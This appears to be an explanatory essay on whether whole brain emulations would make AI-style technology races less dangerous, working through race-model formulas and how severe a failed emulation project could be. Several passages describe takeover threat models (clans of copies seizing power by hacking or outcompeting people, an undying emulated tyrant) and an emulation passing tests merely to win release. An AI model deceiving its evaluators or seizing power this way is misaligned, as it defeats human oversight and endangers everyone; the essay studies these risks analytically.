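# Whether human-derived minds lower the cost of racing in technology race models

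## What is a brain emulation, and why might it change a technology race?

A whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. People who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in emulations because a copy of a person would have that person's aims and habits as well as their intelligence. Engineers who build a mind from scratch have to supply its aims themselves, and may get them wrong.

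A separate line of work uses game theory to study developers who compete to be first with a powerful technology. In these models, developers usually cut safety precautions that each of them would rather keep. Combining the two ideas raises the question of whether racing does less harm when the prize is a copy of a human mind. But developers who expect a milder accident might also be more willing to risk one.

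### Copying a person or building a mind

The modern account of brain emulation starts from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that followed an Oxford workshop of neuroscientists and computing experts. It divides the work into scanning a brain, modelling it and running the model. To scan a brain in enough detail, technicians would probably have to preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice under a microscope. The workshop's consensus was that this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres measure 50 nanometres across or less. Programs would then turn the images into a model by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, finding its synapses (the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons), estimating how each one behaves and entering the results in a database. A large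 computer would run the model, updating the state of every neuron from moment to moment, and would also simulate a body for the brain to sense and move.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue in the roadmap that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. They would need a complete list of its parts and connections, plus the local rules by which those parts change state, and the person's behaviour would emerge from these even if nobody could explain it. This assumption matters a good deal for safety because, if it is right, engineers could copy someone's conscience without having a theory of conscience, but would have little idea how to repair a damaged copy.

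A simulation matches the outward behaviour of a system, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. The difference matters for moral restraint too, because the important question is how a newly powerful mind behaves in situations that the original person never met, where a simulation is least reliable.

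The roadmap also defines levels of success. A database of a brain's parts is near the bottom. The next level is a "functional" emulation, which shows brain-like activity such as the rhythms of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation is higher still and has the full range of human behaviour and learning, but not any one individual's character. An "individual" emulation keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills, and the safety hopes concern this level. Partial emulations, which are working models of some brain functions but do not reproduce a whole person, sit outside this ranking. A project under pressure could stop at any of these stages and still have something useful.

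The alternative is de novo AI, which engineers design or train from scratch rather than copy from a brain. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2018) uses nearly the same term and distinguishes it from both emulation and "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows the brain's general principles without copying a particular brain. Today's large language models count as de novo AI even though their training data is mostly human writing, because training on that writing does not copy a brain's mechanism.

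Brain emulation is far behind AI. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map to date, which covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The map is a wiring diagram and does not run. The start-up Eon Systems claims to have gone further. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, it connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body. However, the brain model came from a 2024 paper, and Eon had not released the new part of its work at the time of the article. For humans, Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest volume mapped down to the synapse at about one cubic millimetre, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 cells. Saad (2025), in *Analytic Philosophy*, calls progress towards detailed human emulation modest and allows that it may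 take decades. Unlike the present race to build AI, a race to emulate a human brain is therefore still hypothetical.

### What a race model is

A race model is a simplified mathematical description of developers who compete to be first with a technology and who each decide how careful to be. These developers, called players, may be laboratories, firms or states. Each player has payoffs, which are numbers that rank the possible outcomes from its point of view. To predict what the players will do, the modeller looks for an equilibrium (strictly, a Nash equilibrium), which is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

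In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a model of this kind for AI. The teams differ in skill, and taking precautions slows a team down. The team that comes out ahead builds the first AI, and the more careful it has been, the more likely the result is to be a success rather than a disaster. Each team likes its own success best and a disaster least, whoever causes it. A rival's success falls in between, but for teams that loathe each other it can be as bad as a disaster.

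Suppose that two equally skilled laboratories both plan to take every precaution, so each has an even chance of winning the race. One considers dropping a round of tests, which would improve its chance of winning but add a small risk of disaster if it wins. If the laboratory minds losing enough, and the tests take enough time, dropping them is the better choice. But its rival has the same reason to drop its own tests. Once both have done so, the odds are even again, and whichever project wins will be less safe than before. Both laboratories then face the same choice about the next round of tests.

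Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect. It stops when one more cut would add more danger than the improved odds are worth, which may be close to full safety or close to none, depending on the circumstances. Both laboratories would prefer their starting position, with even odds and all the tests in place. Neither can return to it alone, because a laboratory that restores its tests while the other does not becomes more likely to lose. The paper therefore recommends building trust, merging projects and making agreements that keep teams away from the equilibrium. Appealing to each team's good sense would do little, since the teams in the model are already behaving sensibly given their own goals.

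In the model, laboratories stop cutting precautions because they fear disaster. Each expects to suffer, along with everyone else, if it wins and its remaining precautions fail. Any proposal to make the disaster milder therefore affects the only restraint on them.

### The hypothesis, and three claims inside it

The hypothesis is that a hasty AI project may release a mind with alien aims, while a hasty emulation project may release something like a person. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that minds could have an enormous range of values, that most ways of remaking the world would kill us, and that designing a powerful AI to avoid all of them is very difficult. Emulations, by contrast, are "a relatively known quantity" and have our values. Her slide at that point showed soldiers marching, a reminder that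 humans also wage war. Eth similarly lists compassion among the safeguards that an emulation would carry over from the brain and that a neuromorphic AI would lack.

That hypothesis depends heavily on what "something" means. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, records the objection that preserving human values might take a more exact copy than making a useful worker does. A racing team has a strong incentive to stop at the useful worker. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a team that fills the gaps in its brain data with machine learning could end up with a mind that passes for human over thirty seconds and slowly diverges after that. So haste may affect both whether the project goes wrong and whether its product is a person at all.

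Even if the copy is faithful, the case for emulation usually merges three claims that have different consequences in a race. Salamon makes all three in one short talk.

The first is that failure is less likely. Because emulations would resemble people, their builders could use what everyone already knows about managing people to work out much of the safety infrastructure before the technology arrived. In a race model, this means that a given amount of carelessness leads to disaster less often.

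A different claim is that failure would be less bad. On this view, accidents may be just as frequent, but when precautions fail, the world faces a disturbed or power-hungry human mind whose motives others can recognise and who may be open to bargaining. The probability of failure stays the same, but the payoff attached to failure is higher. People who ask whether human-derived minds lower the cost of racing are mostly asking about this claim.

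The remaining claim is that the people racing would behave better. Salamon suggests that emulations might take the long view because they could live indefinitely, and that having lived through one upheaval, they might take the risk of another more seriously. She also expects them to coordinate more easily. Even if this is true, it cannot help in a race to build the first emulation, because everyone in that race is still an ordinary human. The claim should count only in a later race, such as one to de novo AI, where emulations could make the decisions.

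One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A brain scan has millions of chances for error, so emulation projects might fail more often than AI projects but do less total damage, if most of the failures were mild. Failures might also be rarer but more damaging. For example, a team might copy a healthy, capable and ruthless person, run a million instances, and cause a catastrophe of a kind that was always unlikely. The claims also have different implications for the players' incentives. If failure becomes rarer or milder, a team has less to fear from cutting precautions and may cut more of them. Only better behaviour among the racers works directly against these cuts.

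### Why the models do not transfer automatically

The race models and the emulation literature developed largely separately, even though some of the same people wrote both. Armstrong and colleagues designed their model for AI and say that it also applies to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage. They never mention emulation, although one of them, Bostrom, had co-written the roadmap with Sandberg five years earlier, and they thank Sandberg in their acknowledgements. The workshop behind the roadmap deliberately set aside the social and economic consequences of emulation.

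Later writing on emulation discusses competition but doesn't model it formally. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a race to the bottom, arguing that nations might abandon their restrictions on emulations for fear of falling behind a less scrupulous rival. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, instead relate the danger to the order in which the research advances, the speed of the available computers, and whether anyone can keep those computers secure. Salamon comes closest to connecting emulation with the study of technology races, since she says explicitly that an arms race can reward teams for dropping safety. However, she is writing about the AI arms race, and discusses emulation mainly as a way to give the leader more time.

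Applying a race model to emulation therefore requires some assumptions. The easiest to grant is probably that the winner gains a large advantage, since a working emulation could be copied as often as there were computers to run it. A much less obvious assumption is that cutting precautions speeds up development. An AI developer can skip a round of safety tests and still have a capable system, but in emulation, much of the precaution consists of scanning more finely and checking the copy against the original, which is also the work of getting the emulation to run. The model applies in full if a careless copy functions well enough to be useful but not well enough to be sane. If a careless copy does not function at all, cutting precautions doesn't help a developer win, so competition creates little pressure to cut them.

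A race model also needs a value for failure. Armstrong and colleagues use the same value for every team, which is reasonable if the disaster kills everyone. But a failed emulation project might harm some teams more than others. An out-of-control copy of one country's general, for example, could harm that country but do much more damage to its neighbour.

The last assumption is that the racers correctly judge how bad failure would be, because the risk they take depends on that judgment. A team that mistook a crude imitation for a faithful copy would take risks suited to a mild accident, and could still cause the disaster in the original model.

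## How do race models produce reckless behaviour?

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues is only a few pages long and mostly uses school algebra. It shows which features of a race lead sensible teams to drop precautions, and therefore what would have to be different about emulation for a race to go better.

### The set-up

Each of n teams has a capability c, its skill at building the technology, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, so μ measures how much skill matters. Taking every precaution lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 10, the most skilled team usually wins and carelessness gains little, but if μ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being careless enough.

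Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster in this model. The winning project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster (whoever causes it) and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

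### Teams that know nothing about their skill

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the position of AI researchers, who know what staff and money they have but not how hard the problem is or which route will solve it.

All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find the equilibrium, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

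A team that cuts its safety level by ε overtakes any rival that would have beaten it by less than ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning with safety level s is worth s on average, and a win by an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains se by winning instead of losing. The benefit of the cut is therefore ε × se/μ.

The cost comes from the cases where the team would have won anyway. These have probability 1/n, and in each of them disaster is now more likely by ε, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, which gives:

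s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, the teams take every precaution and nothing goes wrong. Otherwise the probability of failure is 1 − μ/(en).

According to the derivation, extra competitors are dangerous because they reduce the expected harm from a team's own cuts to safety, though they don't make those cuts any more useful. A team with many rivals will probably lose, and a loser's missing precautions harm nobody. The cutting stops because, as everyone becomes less careful, a victory is less likely to end in success, so there is less to gain by winning.

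For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.8, the formula gives s = 0.8, so the chance of failure is 20%. If both teams took every precaution, each would expect a payoff of 0.75, the average of 1 for winning and 0.5 for losing. In equilibrium each expects 0.6, and neither has improved its odds of winning.

### Teams that know more

In the private-information version, each team knows its own capability, x, but not anyone else's. Its equilibrium safety level is:

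s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

Again, the level cannot go above 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they rarely win and so have little to lose by being careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency in human players. The most capable team still always wins, but the chance of failure in the two-team example rises from 20% to about 64%.

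Teams become surprisingly reckless when they know their own capability. Even the strongest possible team in the example, with x = 0.8, chooses a safety level of only 0.53, compared with 0.8 if it doesn't know its capability. This happens because strong teams use part of their advantage to take more precautions, which brings the teams' scores closer together. Teams that don't know their capability all give up the same amount for safety, so their scores are spread over a range of 0.8, like their capabilities. Once they know, the range shrinks to about 0.27, and a small cut in safety is three times as likely to change who wins.

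In the public-information version, everyone knows everyone's capability, and only the top two teams matter. Call the leader's margin in capability Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the runner-up to undercut it. Suppose that Δ is 0.2, e is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the runner-up would have to go just below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of about 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so undercutting gains it nothing. Had the leader been any more careful, undercutting would have paid. In general the leader's safety level is:

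s = Δ/e

The leader takes every precaution if its margin is at least e. In the example, the probability of failure is about 49%, averaged over all possible margins.

The table gives the chance of failure for this example and for two variations on it, all with μ = 0.8.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 64% | 49% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 68% | 78% | 73% |
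| Two teams, e = 1 | 60% | 73% | 73% |

In this model, risk is always lowest when teams have no information. Whether private or public information is the next safest depends on enmity and on μ. As μ grows, risk falls much faster with private information than with public information, because failure under private information requires even the best team to be weak, while under public information it only requires the best two teams to be close in capability.

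The one exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger arises with private information when skill matters a lot. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of failure is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. With two teams, only those with a capability below 1.5 take any risk. The winner falls below that threshold about 14% of the time, and then fails a third of the time on average. With five teams, the threshold rises to 3 and the winner falls below it about 24% of the time. But the best of five teams tends to be only just below the threshold, so it then fails a sixth of the time on average. The improvement is small and appears only where the risk was already low. With public information and the same values, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 12% to 27%.

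Teams can do little to change μ, because it depends mostly on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest instead directing research towards approaches where carelessness gives a team little advantage. Emulation would be such an approach only if carelessly made copies rarely worked.

### Rivals who differ, and races that luck can decide

The model is deliberately crude. When it was published in a journal in 2016, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that their advice depended on the results holding up in more realistic models. Several people have since built such models.

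Equal enmity is probably the easiest assumption to relax. In the public-information version, the runner-up's enmity limits the leader's precautions. The leader's own enmity doesn't affect the result, because the leader wins anyway. A leader that would be happy to lose must still cut corners if the runner-up hates the thought of losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. Enmity and the gap in capability therefore have to be considered together.

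Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. They find that more decisive races, where a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning, are usually more dangerous. This makes sense, since a team has less reason to drop a precaution if the resulting lead might not win the race.

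Their results also qualify the claim that information is dangerous, since its effect depends on what the teams are likely to find out. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that when states learn about a rival's capabilities, they compete less if they discover they are far apart but have more reason to fight for the lead if they discover they are close. Both effects are present in the formula s = Δ/e, which gives full safety for a large margin and hardly any for a small one.

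### Races that unfold over time

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what its rivals do. Armstrong and colleagues describe the ratchet as a series of small cuts to safety, but they calculate only the final safety levels.

Two recent papers by the same pair of economists let the players react. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they decide to stop, and stopping is permanent. Each further advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the danger is so great that a firm would stop even if it could keep any further lead for good. Each knows that if it stops there, its rival will too. But if news of a stop arrives too slowly, there are also equilibria where neither firm ever stops and disaster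 is certain.

This is compatible with the finding that ignorance is safest, because the two results concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues consider what teams know about each other's skill, which helps them judge how much they might gain by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh consider what firms know about each other's conduct, which lets one firm's restraint bring about the other's. Information about conduct still has a drawback when the firms do not fully trust each other, because with faster detection a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. If both firms wait, neither stops.

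In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the assumption that stopping is permanent. Firms in their model can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading firm stays level with safety knowledge, and the danger rises or stays the same as that firm moves further ahead of it. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

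Whether firms race or pace depends on how dangerous a race would be, which the paper summarises in one number, the effective hazard. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that start level with safety cannot sustain permanent pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows down. Between these values, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

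One of the paper's examples falls in the middle range. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Against a rival that always races, a leading firm's payoff per unit of its initial profit is 0.3396 if it paces itself for a time and 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it makes slowing down alone a mistake, even though both firms would prefer to pace together.

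If this model is right, danger itself can hold firms back, and a safer technology may produce a more determined race, which is the main worry about emulation. If firms can also hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, a cheating firm can build a lead before its rival notices. In most of the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough.

### What the competition contributes

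In the score c − s, each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks). In their model, splitting the industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts a larger share of those resources to speed, which makes disaster more likely.

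The budget also produces a result that the older model could not. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though building the technology has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it might as well stay in and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources can reduce the danger below that critical number, because firms can use them for safety as well as speed, but increases the danger above it.

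In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from competition. The model follows three laboratories from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. Going slower gives safety research more time but also means more time at each dangerous level of capability. Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

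A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. If one rule bound all the laboratories, and was set to maximise their joint payoff, the hurdle would be 0.25% a month, which is simply the cost of waiting. For a laboratory in a race, it is about 8.3%:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Of the 8.3 percentage points, 0.25 come from the loss caused by waiting. Another 0.5 arise because each laboratory ignores the harm its speed does to the other two, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

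With these hurdles, the racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusts κ until racing at that speed is an equilibrium. These two figures are therefore assumptions, and the model cannot be used to predict how fast real laboratories would race. Its contribution is the comparison with a common rule and an estimate of what accounts for the difference.

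That estimate depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories already count the harm they do to each other, removing the contest closes only another 39%. The two causes reinforce each other, as in the formula s = μ/(en), where enmity and the number of teams are multiplied. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's average share falls from 65% to 44%.

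Gan's results on restraint are less encouraging than those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, if one laboratory slows to the pace that a common rule would require, the others cut the share of computing they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction expected if the rule bound every laboratory. Publishing all research findings immediately would reduce the risk much more, because no laboratory could then get ahead, but Gan accepts that real laboratories publish late and keep some work private.

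Racing also offsets some of the benefit of better safety research. In one of Gan's variations, safety research becomes 25% more productive, which would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same speed. But they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. Gan's laboratories cannot change course during the race or choose how much to spend on safety, so this result might not hold in a model where they could.

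### Who suffers from a failure

These newer models all keep the assumption that failure is equally bad for everyone. In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys every laboratory's stake, and in Fudenberg and Koh's two models, it ends both firms' profits. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a disaster affects all states. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about losses to the rest of society, but the firms in their models care only about profit.

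Even a selfish developer has a strong reason to be cautious if it would share in the loss from a disaster. If a failed emulation did little harm to its makers, or only limited harm to everyone, the original model's payoff of 0 would be too low for the team deciding how much risk to take.

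## How bad would a failed emulation project be?

In the original race model, a disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. Let k be the severity of a failure, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the original model's disaster), so that a failure has a payoff of 1 − k. People who favour emulation hope that k would be well below 1, because even if a project's precautions failed, the resulting mind would still be roughly human.

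### The case for human motives

An emulation would inherit its values from the copied brain, so the project would not have to design them. A copied person would remember their family, understand what a promise is and be capable of shame.

Such attachments don't stop people from doing terrible harm, but they affect the kind of harm people do. Most people who seize power want wealth, status, revenge or the triumph of a cause, and nearly all these aims require other people to stay alive. An AI with arbitrary aims might have no use for people at all. Salamon puts the contrast cautiously, saying emulations "do care about your arrangement of atoms, maybe".

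Familiarity should also help people manage a copy, or bargain with one that escaped control. But *Superintelligence 27* reports Bostrom's points that people know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, and that engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand.

A project can also choose whom to copy. A candidate for scanning has decades of past conduct that colleagues can describe, whereas an AI has no record to check before it exists. After the scan, the project could test the copy in many situations, restarting it each time from the same saved state, and then use it only in roles where it had proved reliable. Salamon illustrates this idea with the Panopticon, a prison designed so that guards can watch every inmate, and accepts that moral objections might rule the idea out.

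Choosing and testing mainly make failure less likely, while the attachments should make it less severe. The value of k therefore depends on whether the attachments are still there when a project fails.

### Faithful copies that go wrong

If the copying works perfectly but the project has chosen an untrustworthy person, all of the person's motives survive, including the bad ones. *Superintelligence 27* records the objection that humans are often not very nice, and that human nature may not be a desirable template for a powerful mind.

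A failed emulation project may be worse than the obvious precedent, a human dictator. A dictator depends on soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse an order, and eventually grows old and dies. An emulation could fill all those posts with copies of itself. Salamon describes how a "clan" of copies of one person might take over by outcompeting everyone else economically or by hacking. Ruthless people have done limited damage partly because they needed other people's help, and copying would remove that limit without changing the person's character.

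The project would also have fewer people to choose from than it might seem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay posted online in 2026, points out that scanning would require killing the person, at least temporarily. People with the strongest attachments to others might well be the least willing to volunteer. A project in a hurry could not wait long for someone both admirable and willing.

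A project might instead choose the right person to copy, only for the copy to change. Someone who woke up as software could be cut off from their body, family and legal rights, while having abilities that no human has ever had. The essay's author doubts that even a perfect copy would remain trustworthy in those circumstances. The copy would start with all of the original person's attachments, but isolation might turn them into grief or into resentment of the people running the computers. If the copy gained enough power that nobody could object to its actions, the attachments might remain but influence it less.

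These are recognisable human reactions, so people who knew the original might notice the early signs. The project could then restart the copy from an earlier state, if it still controlled the hardware. The harm from this kind of failure would depend mostly on how much power the copy had gained before anyone noticed the change.

### Copies that are not faithful

Copying errors are a different problem. An emulation needs the rules that neurons follow as well as a map of their connections, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that some of those rules would be hard to get right. Experiments have largely worked out how neurons respond to incoming signals over milliseconds and seconds. The rules for how their connections change over hours and days, as the brain learns, are much less certain. To observe these changes, researchers would need to image the same synapses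 repeatedly in a living brain, but the methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue.

The essay argues that the fast responses tolerate errors fairly well, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak. The learning rules seem much more delicate. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. Changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects a person's cognitive style. Lack of sleep severely disrupts how the brain stores what it has learned. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble someone who had taken a drug for years. People would still recognise the original person, but the copy would learn differently, have less or more control over its emotions, and develop a different personality.

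Most of the human motives would survive in such a copy, at least at first. The author thinks individuals differ mainly in their wiring, which the scan records, so the copy should wake up with the right memories and loyalties. But its ability to weigh those loyalties against anger, fear or temptation could be damaged. The error might be invisible on the first day and grow as the copy learned from experience.

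It is hard to tell how dangerous this would be. The comparison with drugs suggests the result would be more like an altered person than a monster, since most people who take antidepressants or miss a night's sleep remain decent. However, the author adds that wrong rules might push an emulation into states that no biological brain could enter, where medical experience would not help us predict its behavior. The evidence gives good reason to expect some change in personality, but is not enough to predict which change or how large.

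The most extreme case is a brain-like system that is not a person at all. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, another summary of part of Bostrom's book, mentions low-fidelity copies that can do some human tasks but are otherwise alien. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company, OpenMind, that makes something of this kind. It scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and builds an emulation called Emma, setting many of its parameters to the average across those brains. At first Emma is too incoherent to have beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, it resembles a mind that is dreaming or psychotic. Coherent thought takes another million years or so of trial and error.

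Emma eventually thinks much as a human does, but doesn't inherit any particular person's values. OpenMind has to instil values through long training, just as developers of de novo AI must. If the training goes wrong, any human motive could be missing. A system like Emma, or a partial emulation, might have something like fear or a desire for status without the compassion that usually accompanies them in people.

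A project could also make a faithful copy and then lose the person by trying to improve the copy. Salamon warns that once engineers start editing emulated brains, the results "can become inhuman fast". If a small chemical change can alter someone's personality, an attempt to make that person far more intelligent could alter it much more. Such a failure might be almost as unpredictable as a failed AI project, with k close to 1.

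### What a hurried team would leave out

A race would make some of these failures more likely than others. A team can vet candidates fairly quickly, while its engineers are still building the scanners. Checking that a copy is faithful takes much longer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects a project to want to scan and emulate at least one whole mouse brain, and perhaps many, before trying a human one. Even if each round of testing and correction took only two months, which the author considers optimistic, this stage would add several months. A cautious project might also emulate other species first, such as monkeys. A project that skipped these steps and then discovered that its human scan had missed an important molecule could not scan the brain again, because the first scan would have destroyed it.

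A team that needs to save six months is therefore likely to sacrifice fidelity. This is the main difficulty for the argument from human motives, which works best for a faithful copy. A team that took the time to make one has probably taken other precautions too, and is less likely to fail than a careless team, whose product is less likely to have the attachments that were supposed to limit the damage.

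A bad copy might be too impaired to do much harm. The essay suggests that uploading someone might produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane", and such a person would struggle to organise a coup. The most dangerous copies would be competent enough to carry out a plan but lack normal restraint. There may be many ways to make such a copy if, as the essay suggests, thinking and speaking tolerate errors better than learning and emotional control do, because a crude emulation could then keep most of the original's abilities while losing much of the original's character.

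Testing is the more promising answer. An emulation team can compare the copy's behavior with the original person's, a standard that AI developers lack. Old friends could question the copy, and technicians could run identical copies through thousands of different situations. These tests would probably expose a mind that only sounded human. They would be less reliable at catching errors that emerge slowly, because learning how a copy changes over a year may require giving it a year of experience. A copy might also recognize the tests. Bradley and Saad note that Emma could behave well merely to win release, just as a prisoner can follow the rules without sharing the prison's aims.

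Testing also takes time, so a racing team has a reason to cut it short. Selection and testing give us good reason to think a careful project could produce a trustworthy emulation, but much weaker reason to think a careless project's failure would do little harm.

The 2026 essay goes further and questions whether emulations would be more trustworthy than AI even under good conditions. Its author argues that researchers can see far more of what happens inside language models and will have put much more work into designing, aligning and testing them, while humans are not obviously reliable. The author wrote this informal assessment with help from the AI model Claude, and raises the point as a doubt without trying to measure anything.

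The doubt is reasonable for an AI that has received all that work. In a race, though, the alternative to a rushed emulation may be an AI built with the same shortcuts. AI's advantage in visibility might not last either. A computer running an emulation would hold the state of every simulated neuron, so researchers could measure it as easily as they measure the inside of a language model. But they would have had less practice interpreting the measurements, and the appeal of emulation is that engineers could build one without that understanding.

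### Extinction, tyranny or a recoverable accident

Salamon names four stable conditions in which the present situation might end: human extinction, totalitarianism, a controlled "intelligence explosion" (machines rapidly designing ever more capable machines), and an uncontrolled one. She treats emulation as an unstable stage on the way to one of these and thinks it probably improves the odds of a good ending, though she gives no probabilities.

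Extinction seems most likely if the project produces a mind that is not a person, because its aims might be incompatible with human survival. A faithful copy of a power-hungry person seems more likely to create a tyranny, perhaps a very durable one. Human tyrannies often end when the ruler dies or supporters defect. An emulated ruler would not age, and its supporters could be copies of itself, which it could reset if their loyalty weakened.

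A third possibility is an accident from which the world recovers. A disturbed copy might ruin a laboratory, steal a lot of money or crash a power grid before someone switched it off. This is easiest to imagine if the first emulations need so much computing power that only a few can run at once. The argument for a low k depends on the assumption that most failures would be like this.

Combining these endings into one value of k requires knowing how often each occurs and how bad it is. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 failures, 10 cause extinction, 30 lead to lasting tyranny and 60 are recoverable accidents, and that extinction counts as 1 and an accident as 0.05. If tyranny counts as 0.3, on the view that life under a tyrant is still much better than no life, the average severity is 0.22. Someone who believes that permanent tyranny destroys nearly everything worth having might count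 it as 0.9, which raises the average to 0.40. Someone who thinks such a world could be worse than an empty one would count tyranny as more than 1.

Now suppose that haste makes the copies less human, so that 40 of the 100 failures cause extinction and only 30 are recoverable. The two averages rise to about 0.51 and 0.69. Severity then increases as teams take fewer precautions, so a race model that used one value of k for careful and careless teams would make carelessness look safer than it is.

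People may also disagree about which outcomes are failures. If the director of a project scans their own brain and the copy seizes power, most of the world would consider it a catastrophe, but the director might consider it a victory. In a race model, a team decides how much risk to take based on its own view of the outcomes.

The literature on emulation does not settle any of these quantities. *Superintelligence 27* reports Bostrom's conclusion that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition to machine intelligence, but gives no amount. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* supposes that, if emulations are very valuable for safety, having them before a global halt on AI development collapses might lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. The author calls this figure very poorly constrained. It is also a change in the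 probability of catastrophe, so it cannot be converted into a value for how bad a failed emulation project would be.

### Harm to the emulations themselves

All these estimates cover only effects on the rest of the world. The emulation itself may be able to suffer, and Bradley and Saad use the story of Emma to show how a company could wrong such a being while trying to make it safe.

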